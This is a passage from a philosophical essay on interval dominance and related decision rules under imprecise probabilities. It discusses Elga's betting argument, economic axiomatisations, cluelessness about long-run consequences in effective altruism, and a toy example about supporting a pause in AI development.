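|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | keep |
| Take only A | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 | keep |
| Take only B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 | keep |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | discard |

The highest lower bound is 5, so interval dominance rules out refusing both bets. It still lets you take one and refuse the other, which Elga accepts can be reasonable.

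Elga doubts that a plan can bind the person who made it. Once Sally, who cares only about money, has refused A, her choice about B has the same consequences as it would if nobody had offered her A. Elga argues that if she may refuse B when it is the only bet offered, she may also refuse it after refusing A. Someone who uses interval dominance can still advise Sally to choose a plan at the start, when she knows that both bets are coming. But if she refuses A and then reconsiders, the rule gives her no reason to take B.

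Elga also considers rules that give exact answers, such as betting as if the probability of H were the midpoint of its range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you. It is hard to see how evidence too thin to support an exact probability could support an exact price.

Chandler replies that Elga has not shown that every rule for imprecise probabilities permits refusing both bets. Suppose you are certain that you will follow your rule at the second choice, remember what you did at the first, and keep the same opinion of H. Gamma-maximin then never permits refusing both. With Elga's numbers, if you take A, you can then add B for a sure total of $5 or keep A alone, which has a lowest expected value of −$5. You will therefore add B. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because its lowest expected value is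 −$7.50. At the first choice, you foresee this and compare a sure $5 with nothing, so you take A.

Chandler proves that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing both even under these assumptions. These rules let you either take or refuse B, so you can't predict what you will do, and you might reasonably think you have an even chance of taking it. If so, taking A is worth between 0 and 8.75, and refusing A is worth between −3.75 and 5. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance lets you refuse A, and later it lets you refuse B. Chandler's reply is a good defence of imprecise probabilities, but it supports Gamma-maximin more than interval dominance.

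### A defence from economics

In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) derive a more general version of the rule from axioms. Under this version, you prefer f to g if the lowest expected utility of f across one set of distributions is higher than the highest expected utility of g across another. When the two sets are the same, this is interval dominance. Using two sets allows you, for example, to hold a new medical treatment to a higher standard than the existing one.

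Under the main axiom, if you can rank neither f nor g against some sure payoff x, you cannot rank f against g. Interval dominance satisfies this because a payoff that you cannot rank against either option lies within both ranges, so the ranges overlap. The other axioms include that you can rank any two sure payoffs, and that your preference between two options stays the same when you mix both with the same sure payoff in the same proportion.

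The theory describes someone who knows what range of results to expect from each option but does not work out how the options compare in each state. Echenique and colleagues give the example of the ancient Romans, who added wine to water to make it safer without knowing about microbes. They also use the theory to explain a common mistake in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Whatever the others bid, bidding more than the item is worth to you never does better than bidding exactly what it is worth to you, but people in experiments often overbid. Someone who evaluates each bid under a different distribution might fail to rule out overbidding, as if a higher bid would lead the others to bid less.

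This explains why people might follow interval dominance, but it is a weaker argument that they should. Echenique and colleagues prove that such preferences always respect statewise dominance only if they reduce to expected utility with a single distribution. Removing statewise dominated options first, as Troffaes does, therefore conflicts with their axioms unless your probabilities are exact. The axiom about sure payoffs is hard to accept in Chandler's example. A sure payoff of 2.5 lies within both [2, 4] and [1, 3], so the axiom implies that you cannot rank the two acts, even though one pays 1 more than the other in both states.

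The axiom is more reasonable if the ranges are all you have. If two reports estimate the values of different projects without stating what the estimates depend on, you cannot tell whether the projects would do well in the same circumstances. But if you know that two bets are on the same coin, you have no good reason to ignore that fact.

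## What does it say when we are clueless about long-run consequences?

A shared background can stop interval dominance from ruling anything out, and the long-run future is one of the widest backgrounds. This matters most to people who try to count all the consequences of their actions, however distant. They include many effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. These people face a problem that philosophers call cluelessness. The long-run effects of an act may be much larger than its immediate ones, but they are so hard to predict that you can't say which of two acts has the better total consequences.

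### Two kinds of cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers the small good deed of stopping on your way home to help an old lady across the road. You both finish your journeys slightly later, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of your stopping.

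Greaves points out that these effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If an act has many independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. With 10,000 such effects, the expected size of the total is about 80 times that of a single effect. So you can hardly be more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will make history go better.

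You can still compare the expected utilities. For any unforeseeable effect, you have no more reason to think that helping would cause it and walking on would prevent it than to think the reverse. If you give these two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out when you compare expected utilities, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. The philosopher James Lenman objects that equal evidence does not always justify equal probabilities, but Greaves thinks that it does in cases like this.

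Greaves calls this kind of cluelessness simple and contrasts it with a complex kind, in which you have specific reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives with malaria nets might increase the population, or it might reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. Either change could be good or bad. You can't treat these possibilities as symmetrical, because you have evidence about them that points in different directions. A credal set is a natural way to represent your beliefs here.

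### Malaria nets or wishes

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that every $757 to $3,197 given to the foundation did as much good as preventing a young child's death. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per treat. If you count only the immediate effects, the nets are clearly better.

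Mogensen argues that the immediate effects make up very little of the difference in expected value. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the chance of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. A tiny change in the probability of extinction can therefore outweigh the nets' direct benefits. Maximality permits donating to Make-A-Wish if even one distribution in your credal set gives that donation a higher expected value than buying nets.

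Mogensen can't prove that your credal set should contain such a distribution, and appeals to intuition instead. The set need not include every probability that your evidence leaves open, as an example Mogensen cites from the philosopher James Joyce shows. Someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards its grey side has a partner equally biased towards its black side. The coin could have any bias, yet your probability that it lands grey should be exactly 1/2. The old lady's case has a similar symmetry, but the evidence about nets and population does not, so I think Mogensen's intuition is reasonable there.

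A longer list of charities could change the answer. Maximality would rule out Make-A-Wish if some third charity were better under every distribution, even if the malaria charity were not. Mogensen doubts that GiveWell's other top charities would meet this condition because, for all we know, they make extinction very slightly more likely. Mogensen also says that we lack good evidence that projects aimed directly at reducing the risk of extinction work, though they might seem more promising.

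Since interval dominance permits everything that maximality permits, it can't help a donor in this position.

### Why the debate runs on maximality

Van Capelleveen (2022) reviews the options for effective altruists in *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, and reports that Mogensen and the philosopher Anders Herlitz tentatively endorse maximality, while Greaves tentatively endorses a different rule. No one in this debate appears to have adopted interval dominance by name.

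Mogensen's reasoning shows why. He starts by assuming that you should prefer one act to another if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in your credal set. Interval dominance violates this assumption, as when it kept option 6 in the coin example. Among the rules that satisfy the assumption, maximality is attractive because it never requires a preference when the distributions disagree.

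Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) uses the same standard in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* to argue for a more sweeping conclusion, that we can't compare the expected values of any two strategies. "Unawareness" means that we can describe many possible futures only vaguely and have not thought of others at all. DiGiovanni (2026) summarizes the argument in *Cluelessness* and explains that one strategy counts as better than another only if it is better under every plausible way of making our estimates precise.

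One objection is that we should treat the effects we haven't thought of as cancelling out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consequence should change what you expect of those you have yet to discover, and it is unclear by how much. Another objection is that we also understand everyday choices only vaguely, yet we manage to make them. DiGiovanni answers that vagueness matters only when the comparison between acts depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The test is sensible, but it has to be applied to each pair of acts, and it is less obvious that every pair fails it.

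If neither maximality nor interval dominance ranks any option above another, both permit every option. The choice between them matters only if at least one option can be ranked above another.

### A pause in AI development

Suppose you are deciding whether to support a pause in AI development, oppose it or do nothing. You think that the probability that a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe is between 0.45 and 0.65. For simplicity, assume that supporting it is worth 1 if a pause helps and −1 if it does harm, that opposing it is worth the reverse, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that a pause helps, the expected utility of supporting it is

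p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The table shows the ranges for this credal set and for a narrower one. The last column uses the narrower set but adds the value of the rest of the future. Your choice does not affect that value, and its expectation could be anywhere from −10 to 10.

| Option | p between 0.45 and 0.65 | p between 0.52 and 0.65 | p between 0.52 and 0.65, plus the rest of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
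| Support | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.30 | −9.96 to 10.30 |
| Oppose | −0.30 to 0.10 | −0.30 to −0.04 | −10.30 to 9.96 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −10 to 10 |

In the first column, interval dominance permits all three options. So do maximality and E-admissibility, since all three options are worth 0 if p is exactly 0.5. Gamma-maximin picks doing nothing. In the second column, supporting the pause has a lower bound of 0.04, which is above the upper bounds of the other two options, so interval dominance permits only supporting the pause. In the third column, interval dominance again permits all three options, while maximality still permits only supporting the pause.

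A bonus of 0.05 for supporting the pause would settle the choice for someone who thinks the odds are exactly even, but not for someone who leans towards a pause, because only the person who thinks the odds are even is indifferent. This difference is a reply to a possible complaint that the first column treats the two people alike.

A better complaint is that the rule responds unevenly to evidence. Raising the bottom of the range from 0.10 to 0.49 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the rule from permitting everything to permitting only support. Maximality does the same.

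### Total value or difference made

The third column of the table shows that the verdict can depend heavily on what you count. The same is true in cases of simple cluelessness. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1. On Greaves's reasoning, helping is then better by exactly 1 under every distribution, so maximality requires you to help. But if you score each act by the total value of the world, the expected value of the rest of the future varies by much more than 1 across the distributions. The intervals for helping and not helping therefore overlap, and interval dominance permits either.

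Fred Feldman assumed that to compare the expected values of two acts, you must first estimate each one. Greaves agrees that this would be far harder than estimating the difference between them, but points out that it is unnecessary. Applying interval dominance to total value, however, does require the separate estimates.

The obvious remedy is to score each act by the difference it makes compared with doing nothing. Walking on then scores 0 and helping scores exactly 1, so interval dominance requires you to help. The rule now agrees with maximality on every comparison with doing nothing, because that option has a fixed score. Estimates of what a charity achieves per dollar usually use this baseline already.

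This doesn't solve the problem when you compare two ways of doing something. Suppose one programme hands out malaria nets, and another hands out the same nets to the same families and also treats a child's painful infection. The nets do 10 units of immediate good, and their long-run effect is worth between −100 and 100. The treatment is worth 1 unit, and we assume its own unforeseeable effects balance out, as they did for the old lady.

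| Option | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with nets alone |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −110 to 90 |
| Nets alone | −90 to 110 | 0 |
| Nets and treatment | −89 to 111 | 1 |

If you measure the options against doing nothing, interval dominance permits all three. If you measure them against nets alone, it rules out nets alone, because adding the treatment is better by 1 whatever the long-run effect of the nets. The result therefore depends on the baseline, even when the programmes and your beliefs stay the same.

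To compare two options, you have to subtract their expected values under each distribution first and then find the range of the differences. Subtracting one range from the other gives the wrong answer. If you subtract the ends of the range for nets alone from the opposite ends of the range for nets and treatment, you get anything from −199 to 201, but the true difference is exactly 1. The same mistake would suggest that a future with an expected value between −1 and 1 might be better or worse than itself by as much as 2.

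Maximality gives the same answer with any baseline. An option fails maximality exactly when interval dominance would discard it with that option as the baseline. Its own score is then 0, and the rule discards it if some other option scores above 0 under every distribution. With only two options, you can therefore use either as the baseline and get the same answer as maximality. With more than two, you would have to try each option as the baseline to match maximality, and you would lose the saving in work that makes interval dominance attractive.

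A project that is better than doing nothing under every distribution also doesn't always rule out one that might be worse than doing nothing. If one project is worth between 1 and 2 compared with doing nothing, and another is worth between −5 and 50, the first rules out doing nothing, but neither project rules out the other.

### Can you hedge against cluelessness?

Sometimes you can combine options so that their uncertain effects cancel. Suppose one charity increases the population and another reduces it by the same amount. Your donation would do 5 units of immediate good at either charity. The change in population could be worth anything from −100 to 100 for the first charity, and exactly the opposite for the second. Compared with doing nothing, both have a range of −95 to 105, so interval dominance permits keeping your money. If you can split the donation equally, and each half does half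 as much, the result is worth exactly 5 under every distribution. Interval dominance then rules out keeping your money, but it still permits giving everything to either charity.

Splitting the money works for the same reason as the lottery that beat option 5 in the coin example. If you used a lottery to choose between the two charities, though, you would have no reason to prefer the chosen charity to doing nothing once the coin had landed. Splitting the money avoids this problem.

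But hedging requires you to know that the two effects are opposite and about equal in size, and someone who is clueless about population will rarely know that. Hedging also can't remove background uncertainty that every option shares. However you divide your money between two charities, you remain just as uncertain about the rest of the future.

### Grading the comparison

Some critics of maximality would replace its yes-or-no answer with a degree. One index, which Sengupta and Pal proposed in 2000 for ranking intervals, compares the midpoints of two ranges. If M is the midpoint of an option's range and h is half its width, the index for A over B is

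(M_A − M_B) / (h_A + h_B).

The index is greater than 1 exactly when A's lower bound is above B's upper bound, which is the condition for interval dominance. Between −1 and 1, it measures how strongly the comparison favours one option. In the AI example, the index for supporting a pause over doing nothing is 0.5 when p ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.49 increases the index to about 0.88, and raising it to 0.51 increases the index to about 1.14. The index changes gradually, whereas the verdicts of interval dominance and maximality would change abruptly.

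The index also distinguishes between cases that the two rules treat alike. If a project's value compared with doing nothing ranges from just below zero to a million, both rules let you do nothing, but the index is almost 1. It is hard to believe that such a small possible loss should count as much as a large one.

However, the index uses each option's separate range, so a background shared by both options affects it and can even reverse the ranking. Suppose your credal set consists of three experts' distributions and their averages. Option A is worth 4 to the first expert and 0 to the other two, while option B is worth 1 to all three. The ranges are 0 to 4 for A and exactly 1 for B, so the index for A over B is 0.5. Now add a background that the first two experts value at −2 and the third at 2. The ranges become −2 to 2 for A and −1 to 3 for B, so the index falls to −0.25.

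Interval dominance can stop giving a verdict in this way, but it never reverses one. A defender of the index could reply that what matters is the total outcome, which the background affects, and that the reversal happens only where maximality gives no verdict anyway. I don't find this convincing, because each expert's opinion of the difference between A and B hasn't changed.

The credal set doesn't represent distributions near its middle as more plausible than those near its edge. If you have reasons to think they are, you could represent those reasons directly, for example by narrowing the set. Otherwise, using the midpoint adds information you don't have.

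### If nearly everything is permitted

A rule that lets you give to either charity, and either support or oppose a pause, may seem useless. Mogensen does not welcome this result, and concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes both the long run and our uncertainty seriously while supporting the usual effective altruist priorities. One could reject the rule for this reason, but DiGiovanni points out that having to choose something does not by itself give you a reason to think that one option has better consequences.

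DiGiovanni responds to the complaint by arguing that other values can still guide you. Even if you can't compare total consequences, you can have reasons to be honest or compassionate. You might also set aside the consequences you are clueless about and act on the rest, which would probably favour causes with near-term benefits. A donor could then choose the malaria nets because they save children's lives, without claiming to know how they will affect the world in a thousand years.

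This is a good answer when your evidence favours neither option, but it is a poor defence of interval dominance in the choice between nets alone and nets with treatment. In that choice, a donor who cares only about doing good already has a reason to pay for the treatment. Interval dominance leaves out that reason because it compares the two programmes under different assumptions about the same nets.
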